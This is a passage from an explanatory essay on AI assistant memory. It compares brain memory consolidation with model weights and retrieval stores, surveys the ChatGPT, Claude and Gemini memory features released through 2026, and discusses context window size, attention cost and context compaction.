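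*Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) likewise reads the evidence as a sign that vivid recall of an episode requires the hippocampus. It describes complementary learning systems theory as holding that only general knowledge reaches the neocortex. But McClelland and colleagues had allowed that the neocortex could eventually preserve the party too, if replays of the moon landing included it often enough. So the dispute is partly about how often detailed episodes reach the neocortex. Kumaran and colleagues accept that some evidence favors lasting dependence on the hippocampus for details.

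The two sides disagree about what happens, and neither explains precisely which memories should move. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, propose that the brain should consolidate a memory only as far as doing so improves its predictions about new situations. Their model has three parts. A "teacher" represents the environment and generates examples from a fixed rule plus random noise. A "notebook" stores the examples, as the hippocampus would, and replays them to a "student" that learns slowly, like the neocortex.

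In one set of simulations, the notebook held 100 examples. With no noise, more replay kept improving the student's predictions. With moderate noise, replay helped at first, but eventually the student began to overfit, which means it fit its weights to the noise in those examples and its predictions on new ones became worse. When the noise was far stronger than the rule, even a little replay could do harm.

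Sun and colleagues describe a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. It would help her to learn that birds can catch fish and that fresh strawberries taste sweet, but not to learn that fathers' shirts match strawberries, although her father's did that day. In their theory, the shirt can remain an episodic memory, and retrieving it always requires the hippocampus. That would help explain why only some old memories survive damage to the hippocampus. But nobody yet knows how to measure how predictable experiences are in real life or in most past experiments, so the theory fits those experiments only loosely.

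A fact can be predictable even if it can't be deduced. Nothing about the name Paris implies that it is the capital of France, but the fact is the same every time it comes up, so it is worth consolidating.

### From the brain to an assistant

In an assistant, the model's weights correspond to the neocortex. Pretraining is slow and interleaved, since developers mix examples from the whole body of text and change the weights a little at a time. Saved notes and retrieval stores correspond to the hippocampus, because they store a single remark immediately without changing the weights. The context window is harder to place, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares in-context learning with both the hippocampus and working memory. The window takes in details at once, like the hippocampus, but loses them when the session ends, whereas a hippocampal memory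 can last for years.

Current assistants lack a pathway from their memory stores to the model's weights. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge and generalizes from it, so it resembles a neocortex that stopped learning when training ended. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes current memory systems as "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex", which goes too far if it means the whole assistant.

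An assistant with a retrieval store can look up what happened on Monday, but its weights don't change even after months of use. The patient H.M. had nearly the opposite problem, since he lost most of the fast learning system while the slow one went on learning.

Fine-tuning, or further training of the weights, could supply the pathway, and the overnight training by Dennis and colleagues is one attempt at this. But machine replay usually differs from the brain's. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) points out that the hippocampus replays sequences that combine several senses and keep events in order. Deep Q-Network, by contrast, replayed its moves in shuffled order, because training on consecutive, similar moments made its learning unstable.

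A feature may have a name borrowed from sleep, such as OpenAI's "dreaming", whether or not it changes any weights. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) discuss sleep-time compute, in which software reorganizes an assistant's stored text between sessions. They regard the result as better notes rather than consolidation. By the test in the previous section, though, it could count as consolidation if the software wrote down what Nadia's late deliveries had in common and the assistant used that lesson without the original records. The lesson would still be text, and it would help only when the software put it in the context window.

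### Whether exact storage removes the need

The brain might use two learning systems to get around weaknesses that machines don't have. A hippocampal memory fades, and if it fades before it has been replayed enough times, its details are lost. A computer can keep every word of every conversation, replay it years later, and use it to train a new model when the old one is replaced. So a machine has much less reason to train its weights on new experience quickly.

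Even when new records are stored exactly, training a model on them alone can interfere with its old knowledge. Replaying all the pretraining text every night would be far too expensive, but the developer can mix in a sample of it or have the model generate examples of what it already knows. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the brain might do something like the latter, interleaving new memories with activity generated from what the neocortex already knows. SDFT, the training method in the last section that keeps a model close to its own earlier answers, works on a similar principle.

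The machine could avoid the risk by searching its records instead of ever changing its weights. Sun and colleagues tested a simple version of this. Their notebook alone recalled stored examples accurately but predicted new ones poorly, because a new example with many features is almost never close to an old one. The student alone, which received each example only once, did better than the notebook. Both together did best, especially when examples were limited but fairly predictable. But their notebook only looked for the closest match, whereas a language model that reads five retrieved records can compare them and work out a rule.

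Xu and colleagues try to say when that will be enough. They consider tasks that combine two known concepts, such as two special clauses in a firm's contracts. With k concepts there are k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. Suppose a frozen model always answers correctly when the exact pair is in its store, and gets at most a share a of the other pairs right by reasoning from retrieved examples. To reach an overall accuracy of g, where g is higher than a, the store must then contain at least

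n = (g − a)/(1 − a) × k(k − 1)/2

pairs. With 20 clauses there are 190 pairs. If the model gets 60% of unfamiliar pairs right and the firm wants 90%, the store needs three-quarters of them, or 143. With 40 clauses, it needs 585 out of 780. A learner that changes its weights could need far fewer if a simple rule governs how clauses combine, because it only has to see enough examples to find the rule.

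The argument depends almost entirely on a. If the model can get 90% of unfamiliar pairs right from the examples it retrieves, the formula no longer requires a minimum number of stored pairs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that better retrieval or a written rule can raise a. They offer no experiment comparing the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power, and earlier comparisons favor different methods on different tasks. Models have since become much better at reasoning from text, so the formula probably applies to fewer tasks than it once did. It likely still applies to tasks whose rules are hard to state or absent from public text, and a good part of learning a job involves such tasks.

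Even a machine with excellent consolidation would benefit from keeping its records. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), which McClelland also co-wrote, begins with a known weakness of language models. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can learn to answer "Who did Plato teach?" but may fail on "Who taught Aristotle?" because training stored the fact in a form suited only to the first question. The model answers both easily when the original sentence is in its context window.

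Rats can learn things before they have any use for them. In experiments from the 1920s onward, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered past food and water in a maze without taking any. When they later became thirsty, they went straight to the water. Lampinen and colleagues argue that an exact record gives a machine the same flexibility, because the model can reread it when a new question comes up. Their models did better on many tasks of this kind when given the relevant records. But the experimenters chose those records, so the tests show the value of having the right record at hand, not whether a search would find it. Training on reworded versions of each fact, as Dennis and colleagues do, can provide some of the same flexibility if someone guesses the future questions.

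A machine therefore has good reason to keep both systems, though its reasons partly differ from the brain's. It also has an advantage over the brain in deciding what to consolidate. Sun and colleagues show that a learner can hold back some of its records, often 10% to 20%, and stop training when its predictions on those records start to get worse. They doubt that a brain would set experiences aside in this way, but a company with complete logs can easily do it. For Nadia's job, the hotel's delivery hours would stay in the store, where someone can correct them the day they change, and the model would train on hundreds of past orders to learn where the next one is likely to go wrong.

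## Memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini since 2024

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all carry information about a user from one conversation to later ones by placing saved text in the context window. OpenAI and Google began with notes that users had to ask the assistant to save, while Anthropic began with a search of old conversations. As of late 2026, all three assistants also save details without being asked.

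### ChatGPT

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, called saved memories, appeared in early 2024. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) dates it to February, while OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the post that introduced the 2026 system, gives April. A user could type "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and ChatGPT would add a line to a list for use in later chats. It wrote to the list only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as the word "remember". OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, deleting a chat did not delete the memories saved from it, which the user had to delete separately.

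In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that writes memories from a user's chat history. Search Engine Journal reported that the update was for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of someone who once mentioned liking Thai food and might now get a Thai suggestion when asking what to have for lunch. ChatGPT did not keep every detail of past chats, so OpenAI still advised people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always take into account.

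Free users waited longer for the full feature. TechRadar announced in a June 2025 headline, quoted by Gaertner, that they could "finally stop re-explaining themselves". But a year later, OpenAI wrote that it was only now able to offer them a version of dreaming that met its quality standard.

That version arrived on June 4, 2026, with a rebuilt system called Dreaming V3. Until then, dreaming had supplemented the saved list, and OpenAI judged that it had never been good enough to work alone. OpenAI released the new system first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and to the free and Go plans within weeks. It had cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth of the earlier level, which made the wider release practical and allowed more memory on the Plus and Pro plans.

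OpenAI redesigned the system partly because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom have now used it for years. A list that the user maintains by hand may work for a few months, but Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works* quotes the company as saying that the old memories often went stale and could contradict one another.

### Claude

Anthropic released a search of past chats for Claude's Max, Team and Enterprise plans on August 11, 2025, according to its *Release notes* (2026). A user might ask, "What did we discuss about the new warehouse?" and Claude would look for the answer in the chat history. *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, from the technology site BGR, cites an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that this was not persistent memory and that Claude would search only when told to and would not build a profile of the user.

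A month later Anthropic added a feature much closer to a profile. It condensed a user's conversations into one summary, refreshed it every 24 hours and supplied it to each new conversation. Anthropic released the feature to Team plans on September 11, 2025, to Enterprise plans a week later, to Max and then Pro subscribers starting October 23, and to free users on March 2, 2026.

That summary didn't include chats inside a project, which is a workspace for related conversations and files. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each project has its own memory and summary, and a search inside one project doesn't reach the others. A consultant could therefore use separate projects to keep two clients' details apart.

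On July 10, 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's daily memory summary with separate entries sorted by topic, which Claude reads and updates during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation can already use the new date. Under the old system, the change could take up to a day to appear unless the user told Claude directly to update its memory.

Anthropic and OpenAI had moved in opposite directions within about five weeks. A background process like OpenAI's can compare many conversations before writing a memory, so it has a good chance of detecting conflicting remarks or a recurring wish. But it runs after the conversation, so new information becomes available later than it would if the model wrote memories during the chat. A model that writes during the chat has to select what to save based on the current conversation and existing entries.

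From August 25, 2026, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, also used the same memory, but only when Cowork ran on Anthropic's computers rather than the user's. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who explains once, in chat, how a team defines its metrics, after which Cowork uses those definitions in every quarterly review it prepares.

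Some gaps in Claude's memory are deliberate. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic uses a gluten allergy as its example of something Claude will remember only if the user changes this setting, so with the default settings, Claude may well have no record of the hiker's peanut allergy on Thursday. Claude never stores certain other information, such as government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks.

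The July 2026 change also affected deletion. With the daily summary, deleting a conversation removed its content from Claude's memory within a day. Now a topic entry stays after its conversation is deleted, until someone deletes the entry too. Anthropic moved most users to the new system and told users who noticed something missing to export the old memory and paste it into a chat. In August 2026 the old version was still available on Enterprise plans.

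Developers who build agents on Claude have had a separate memory tool since September 2025. The model issues commands to create, read, edit or delete files in a memory folder. The developer's software carries out the commands and stores the files, so the developer controls where they are kept and for how long.

### Gemini

Google launched saved info, Gemini's first memory feature, on November 19, 2024, for paying subscribers who used Gemini in English. Users could type entries on a settings page or ask Gemini in a chat to save them. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". Google's *Release Notes* (2026) compares the feature to giving Gemini a user manual. On March 13, 2025, Google dropped the subscription requirement and extended the feature to more users in over 40 languages.

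On February 12, 2025, Gemini became able to refer to past chats, six months before Claude did. The feature was also limited at first to paying subscribers using it in English, who could ask about something they had discussed or request a summary of an old conversation.

In August 2025 Google made the process automatic. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* describes a setting under "Personal context" that lets Gemini learn details and preferences from past conversations. Google turned it on by default, starting with one model in selected countries. In one example, a user who has talked about a favorite comic book, but never asked Gemini to remember it, asks for a birthday party theme "unique to me", and Gemini suggests a party based on a character from the book. Google also introduced temporary chats, which it keeps for up to 72 hours and does not use for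 personalization or training.

Personal Intelligence, which began on January 20, 2026, connects Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search if the user agrees, so the assistant can use information beyond what users have told it. An inbox or photo library is too big for the context window, so Google's software selects a few details, a step Google calls context packing. In an example from Android Authority, a user asks about tires, and Gemini can find the car model in an email and the tire size in a photo before making a suggestion. Google started with subscribers in the United States and later extended the feature to most of the world, but not to the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

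Since March 26, 2026, users have also been able to import memories from other assistants into Gemini. Gemini supplies a prompt, which the user pastes into the old assistant to get a summary of what it has stored about them, and the user then pastes that summary into Gemini (Google, *Make the switch*, 2026). Users can also upload a ZIP file of their old conversations, then search and continue them. The feature is available only to adults with personal accounts, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*).

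The import shows that these products' memories can be moved between models as text. ChatGPT and Gemini run on models with different weights, but a page of text is enough to carry one assistant's knowledge of a user to the other. A skill stored in ChatGPT's weights could be moved to Gemini this way only to the extent that ChatGPT could put it into words. Anthropic offers a similar import and export, which it describes as experimental.

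Google has since extended Gemini's memory to voice, so spoken conversations can also draw on past chats (9to5Google, *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info*, June 2026). In November 2026, Google added a memory summary that users can read, correct and delete. Its categories include relationships, professional background and projects, and travel and devices (Emirates 24|7, *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary*, 2026). The summary is officially for adults in the United States on a paid plan, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country (*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, 2026).

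### The three assistants in late 2026

The three products have become more alike, but they still differ in when they save memories and how much of those memories users can see.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it saves information | A background process keeps a broad summary current | The model writes short topic entries during chats | The software learns details and preferences from past chats |
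| Use of old conversations | When they seem likely to improve a reply | Search on paid plans | When they seem likely to improve a reply |
| Other material | Custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Cowork tasks that run in the cloud | Custom instructions, Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, if connected |
| What the user can edit | A memory summary | A list of topics | A memory summary, officially for US subscribers |

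Anthropic says the list of topics contains everything Claude remembers, whereas ChatGPT's summary is only an overview. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but does not delete the original information. These limits make ChatGPT's memory harder to study from outside, because an experimenter who gets a wrong answer cannot always tell whether the system failed to save a fact or failed to use it.

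Not every ChatGPT user has the new system. Features vary by plan and region, and some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories.

### One trip through the 2026 ChatGPT system

OpenAI illustrates its system with a trip to Singapore. Suppose the traveler lives in California, and follow what happens to the information:

1. In the spring, the user plans several trips with ChatGPT. In the course of these chats he mentions that he photographs wildlife, needs a hotel with strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. He also mentions a work trip to Singapore in July. He never asks ChatGPT to remember any of this.
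2. The background process goes through his conversations and combines what it finds. OpenAI does not say how often this happens or how long the result may be.
3. The result is a set of memories, which OpenAI calls the memory state. One of them might read "You're going to Singapore in July". The user can look at an overview on the memory summary page and correct a mistake by highlighting it.
4. He opens a new chat and asks for help with the free days after his work. The software judges that stored information would improve the answer and supplies the relevant part to the model along with the question.
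5. July passes. The process changes the memory to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to using his home as his location.

In OpenAI's example, a model without the information in step 4 suggests a standard tour of Marina Bay, food markets and museums. With that information, it plans a day around a bird park and a night safari, schedules breaks in air-conditioned places and recommends restaurants that take reservations.

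Step 5 fixes an error that OpenAI says was typical of older systems. In its example, a user back in California asks for take-out that is still open. With the stale memory, the model gives the time as 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and lists all-night restaurants there. With the updated memory, it suggests places near his home.

The date lets ChatGPT revise the memory even if the user never mentions the trip again. But if the user canceled the trip without telling ChatGPT, this revision could replace a correct memory of a plan with a false memory of a visit once July has passed.

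Throughout this cycle the model's weights stay the same, so any improvement in its answers is in-context learning.

The privacy settings also indicate that memory can't depend on changes to the model's weights, because it works just as well with training switched off. OpenAI may train its models on chats and memories from personal accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, but users can turn that off and keep memory on. Google separated training from memory for Gemini in November 2026, according to *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline* (Bonggolto, 2026).

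### OpenAI's tests of the three systems

OpenAI compared its 2024 system (saved memories), its 2025 system (saved memories with the first version of dreaming) and its 2026 system (Dreaming V3) on three aims.

The first aim is to carry useful context forward. OpenAI's example is an underwater photographer who asks what to buy so the camera can control the flash automatically. Without memory, the model can only give a general checklist, and the user must work out what fits. With memory, it has the exact camera, waterproof housing and two flash units from earlier chats, so it recommends a particular trigger and warns that one trigger probably won't work with both flashes. In the test, the model gets credit for correctly using the relevant facts about the user.

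The second aim is to follow preferences and constraints. If a user has said she is vegetarian and later asks for help with meals, the test checks whether the suggestions are vegetarian. Preferences here include instructions about how to respond and facts that imply a preference, such as living near San Francisco.

The third aim is to stay current. The right answers to its prompts change as time passes, as with the take-out request after the trip.

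The 2024 system scored 41.5% on the first test, according to Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026). Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the later scores on all three tests. It labels the last test "long-term accuracy", a slightly misleading name for a test about the passage of time.

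| Aim | 2025 system | 2026 system | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry facts forward | 67.9% | 82.8% | 46% |
| Follow preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% | 36% |
| Stay current | 52.2% | 75.1% | 48% |

ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose most in 2025, by 26.4 percentage points, when it began to use chat history. The 2026 rebuild raised that score by another 14.9 points. The rebuild's largest improvement, 22.9 points, was in staying current, which fits OpenAI's account of why it replaced the saved list.

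These are large improvements, but the remaining failures would matter at work. If a task depends on three remembered facts and the assistant uses each one correctly 82.8% of the time, it gets all three right only about 57% of the time (0.828³ ≈ 0.57), assuming the failures are independent. A quarter of the time-sensitive answers are still wrong, and a user might not notice when an answer relies on an old address or treats a finished project as current.

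It is also unclear from the scores how much of the progress came from the memory system. OpenAI's models improved between 2024 and 2026, and a better model can make better use of the same notes. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same model for all three systems. It also does not give scores for ChatGPT without memory, which are needed to calculate the gain from memory. That baseline is probably close to zero for the photographer's equipment, because a model could hardly guess the exact camera, but it is certainly higher for preferences, since some meal suggestions are vegetarian by chance.

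Each test also uses a prompt to which some stored information is relevant. OpenAI reports no score for prompts where the assistant should not use a memory. A system that mentioned the user's diet in every answer could still score well on suggesting vegetarian meals.

The three tests cover only information and preferences, not whether ChatGPT gets better at a kind of work after doing it many times for the same person. An assistant that scored 100% on all of them would always have the right facts about its user and apply them correctly. That would be a great help to the photographer, but the scores would not show that ChatGPT had become any better at planning underwater shoots.

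OpenAI says that it improved ChatGPT's ability to apply preferences while developing the new system, and that the model is "rewarded" for using context correctly. This may mean that OpenAI trained a model on similar tasks. Such training would change the weights to make the model better at reading memories for every user, but it would not put one user's experience into the weights.

### The releases and the six demands

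Durability is the easiest of the six demands for these products to meet, because a saved line of text lasts until someone deletes or rewrites it. It is less certain that a detail will be saved. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory does not retain every detail of every conversation, so it might drop a hotel's delivery hours if they were mentioned only once in a long chat. The original chat would still contain the hours, but the software would have to look there to find them.

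All three assistants now save information without being told to. ChatGPT has done so from chat history since April 2025, Gemini since August 2025 and Claude since September 2025. The companies' examples are mostly things the user said in passing, such as a favorite comic book or a new deadline. An assistant would have to see both versions of an email to pick up an unstated preference, as Nadia did from her rewritten emails, perhaps because the owner pasted them into a chat or connected a mailbox. This is a plausible use of Claude's memory, which covers communication preferences and working style, but none of the companies demonstrated it in their announcements.

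Dreaming partly meets the demand for consolidation, because it combines many conversations into a shorter account. But the demand was for more than a summary, and OpenAI's examples only combine tastes and plans that the user had stated more or less outright. OpenAI reports no test in which ChatGPT has to find a pattern that no single conversation contains and then use it after the conversations are gone. An outside researcher could try this with Claude, whose topic entries remain when the user deletes the chats that produced them.

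The products also try to recall selectively. ChatGPT looks for past context only when it is likely to help, and Gemini makes a similar choice among chats and connected apps. OpenAI's score of 82.8% suggests that ChatGPT usually uses the right fact when a question calls for it, but there is no test of whether it leaves out unwanted memories.

The 2026 rebuild made the most progress on revising outdated facts. The Singapore example includes a dependent fact, because the end of the trip also changes which restaurants and time zone the assistant should use. According to the published score, one answer in four is still wrong, and the score doesn't show whether updates ever damage memories that should have stayed the same.

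These releases hardly address integration into skill, which requires an assistant to improve at new kinds of task for which it has no stored explanation from the user. They can improve work that applies something the user has explained, such as a quarterly review that uses the team's own metrics. But none of the three companies reported measuring improvement on new kinds of task when it announced its memory features.

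## Whether a long enough context window amounts to memory

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry over selected details partly because a user's whole history would not fit in the context window. If the window were big enough, the software could put everything in it. Patel's model picked up his style from a few rewritten paragraphs and lost it when the session ended, so he might have had much less to complain about if the session had lasted six months.

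The research group Epoch AI suggests that a model with billions of tokens of context could keep learning after its release through in-context learning alone, and it points to a similar idea sketched by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Some definitions of continual learning require the weights to change, but Epoch AI uses a broader one because it mainly wants to know whether a model can keep acting on new information.

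An AI doing Nadia's job this way would have every email and order since March in its context window. When the beach bar ordered steel chairs, the seaside hotel's complaint about rust would be in the same text, so the model could connect the two. A saved note would help only if the software had selected the complaint to save in spring.

### Window sizes from 2023 to 2026

Google's PaLM 2 had a context window of 8,000 tokens in May 2023. Anthropic's Claude 2 had 100,000 that July, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had 2 million in May 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had 10 million in April 2025. From data like these, Epoch AI estimated that the longest windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023.

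That growth has stopped among the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and so does Gemini 4 Neon, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. If the longest window had kept growing 30-fold a year after Llama 4 Scout, it would hold nearly 3 billion tokens by December 2026.

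According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 offered developers a context window of a million tokens, GPT-5.2 cut it to 256,000, and GPT-5.4 restored the million in March 2026. A model can also have a smaller window in a chat product than it does for developers. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, half of what developers get.

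### How much work fits in a window

Epoch AI first considers an AI that records its work as screenshots, assuming two images per second at 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens per second. At that rate, a million tokens last about half an hour, ten million last not quite six hours, and ten billion last about eight months.

The eight months include nights and weekends. Ten billion tokens come to roughly 5,600 hours of recording, which is almost three years of work for someone with a normal job. A working year of 2,000 hours would need

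2,000 × 3,600 × 500 = 3.6 billion tokens

or about 3,600 times what the leading models can take in today.

Text is far more compact. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, which adds 60,000 tokens. It rounds the total up to 100,000 a day and suggests that about 40 million tokens of text and audio might hold several months of work. That estimate is cautious, because 40 million tokens would last more than a year at that rate, and a working year of 250 days would take 25 million.

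| Window | Screenshots, two per second | Text and speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 working days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 working days |
| 25 million | 14 hours | 1 working year |
| 3.6 billion | 1 working year | 144 working years |

So the answer depends mostly on what a worker has to record. Nadia's job is mostly emails, orders and calls, so 25 million tokens is a reasonable guess. Patel's video editor has to look at pictures, but might not need two per second. One screenshot every ten seconds would cut the working year from 3.6 billion tokens to 180 million. But Epoch AI warns that a screen full of text may need more than 250 tokens to record legibly.

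### The cost of attention

Language models use a calculation called attention to relate each token to earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the model adds to its representation of the token. In "the chairs rusted, so the hotel returned them", attention lets the model add information about the chairs to its representation of "them".

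With n tokens, the model makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in each layer. A thousand tokens require about 500,000 comparisons and two thousand require about 2 million, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to n, so attention accounts for little of the total in a short chat and most of it in a very long one.

Patel used this to argue against the proposal in a July 2025 interview. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), he thought going from 2 million tokens to a billion was economically implausible without a new architecture. That step would multiply the comparisons by 500², or 250,000. His argument is strong against a window full of screenshots but weaker against a working year of text, which needs 12.5 times as many tokens as a 2-million-token window and about 156 times as many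 comparisons. Even so, Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind decided against releasing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive.

The model also has to store the keys and values, because it reuses them for every new token it writes. In a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number, each token takes up 80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte. A million tokens take 328 gigabytes, a year of text takes 8 terabytes, and a year of screenshots takes almost 1,200 terabytes. This is fast, expensive memory, and each user needs a separate share of it.

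When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, caching lets the provider load the stored keys and values instead of computing them again. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, and Artificial Analysis lists a 98% discount for cached input, so rereading a full window costs about 16 cents. If Anthropic sold a longer window at the same rates, a working year of text would cost $200 to read once and $4 for each later request. A year of screenshots would cost $28,800 and then $576 per request. These figures are optimistic, because the price per token would probably rise as attention came to dominate the cost. An agent may also make dozens of requests during one task.

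A cache is also temporary. TrustList reports that OpenAI keeps one for GPT-6.2 Astra for 30 minutes or, at a higher price, for 12 hours, so an assistant left idle over a weekend would have to read everything again. Anthropic explains in its documentation that cached text still takes up room in the window. If someone corrects a sentence early in the text, the model has to recompute the keys and values after it. A new model with different weights has to start from the original text.

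Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons by letting each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. If a model with a million tokens in its window selected 2,000 earlier tokens for each new one, it would make about 2 billion comparisons in each layer instead of 500 billion. But the selection itself has to take little compute, and it can miss relevant tokens, so sparse attention resembles a retrieval store inside the model. It also doesn't reduce storage unless the model discards the keys and values it is unlikely to need.

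Linear-time architectures replace the growing store with a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates after each token. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text and storage stays constant, so in principle the text could go on forever. But a fixed-size set of numbers can't preserve every detail of an unlimited text. New material has to overwrite or blend with old material, so a delivery time mentioned once in March could easily be lost. Some models therefore combine layers of this kind with ordinary attention layers, which takes less computation on long text than attention alone but brings back part of the growing store.

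### Accuracy in a full window

A model may accept a million tokens and still use them poorly. Epoch AI's data, based on two tests, give the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80%. That length was 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a 10-million-token window, and about 2,400 for GPT-4.1, which has a window of one million. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 877,000, but the previous month's version reached only about 26,000, so the measure is rather erratic. Epoch AI still found that the figure for the best models grew more than 250-fold in nine months.

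Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, found that accuracy fell as the input grew, often unevenly, even on simple tasks such as copying out a series of repeated words. They changed only the length of the input and kept the difficulty constant, to rule out the possibility that longer text contained harder questions. They expected accuracy to fall further on real work, since it is usually harder than copying.

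Newer models have largely overcome one version of this problem. In OpenAI's multi-round co-reference resolution test (MRCR), the model reads a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model then has to reproduce the answer to one of those requests. For example, the conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about rain, and the model has to return the third poem. Searching for "rain" isn't enough, because it turns up all eight.

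In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on the eight-request version with between 512,000 and a million tokens of text, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% at a million. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, at 76%, but its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 32.2%, according to CodingFleet. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in the same range as GPT-5.4 and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had already reached 98.5% in the shorter range, according to AnotherWrapper's *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)* (2026). Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, that OpenAI may have solved one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

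He is probably right about that problem. But the test tells the model exactly what to look for, and the answer appears word for word in one place. A customer ordering chairs for a beach bar doesn't ask for a particular complaint about rust, so the model has to work out for itself that past complaints about rust are relevant.

A long history can also make a model behave worse. Epoch AI cites Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Models in 2025 sometimes went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Users had a milder version of this problem when a model focused so much on its earlier mistakes that they preferred to open a new chat. They can't do that with an assistant that must keep its whole history. Newer models may well cope better, but MRCR scores don't show whether they do, because the test only measures whether a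 model can quote earlier text.

### Context compaction

An agent that works for days fills its context window many times. To let it continue, the software has the model summarize its work so far, then opens a new window with the summary instead of the full history. Developers call this context compaction. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model stayed focused across millions of tokens. The model's window holds only one million, so a task of that length has to run through several windows.

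Anything the model leaves out of the summary is lost. OpenAI's examples of such information are why an attempted fix failed and how a component of a program behaves. Patel's optimization in Claude Code was lost this way.

Repeated summaries make the loss worse. Suppose each compaction leaves a 100,000-token summary in a million-token window, with room for 900,000 new tokens. A working year of text would then require about 27 compactions. If each one preserved 95% of the details in the previous summary, only about a quarter of those from the first window would survive (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). The 95% figure is invented, and a good model would drop unimportant details first. But it has to judge importance without knowing what will matter in later months, and the rust would seem unimportant once the seaside hotel had its refund.

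Compaction can still be much better than throwing the history away. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can find its way around unfamiliar interactive environments. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. The second run was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. Because the software changed both things, the comparison doesn't show how much compaction contributed, but the model clearly did better when it could build on its earlier work.

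OpenAI has since tried to avoid summaries of summaries. In its programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that the notes omit. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option in September 2026 and planned to make it the default within weeks. It published no measurement of how much lost detail the new method recovers. OpenAI thus dealt with a full window by adding external storage, in the form of saved notes and a retrieval store, rather than enlarging the window.

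### A very long window and the six demands

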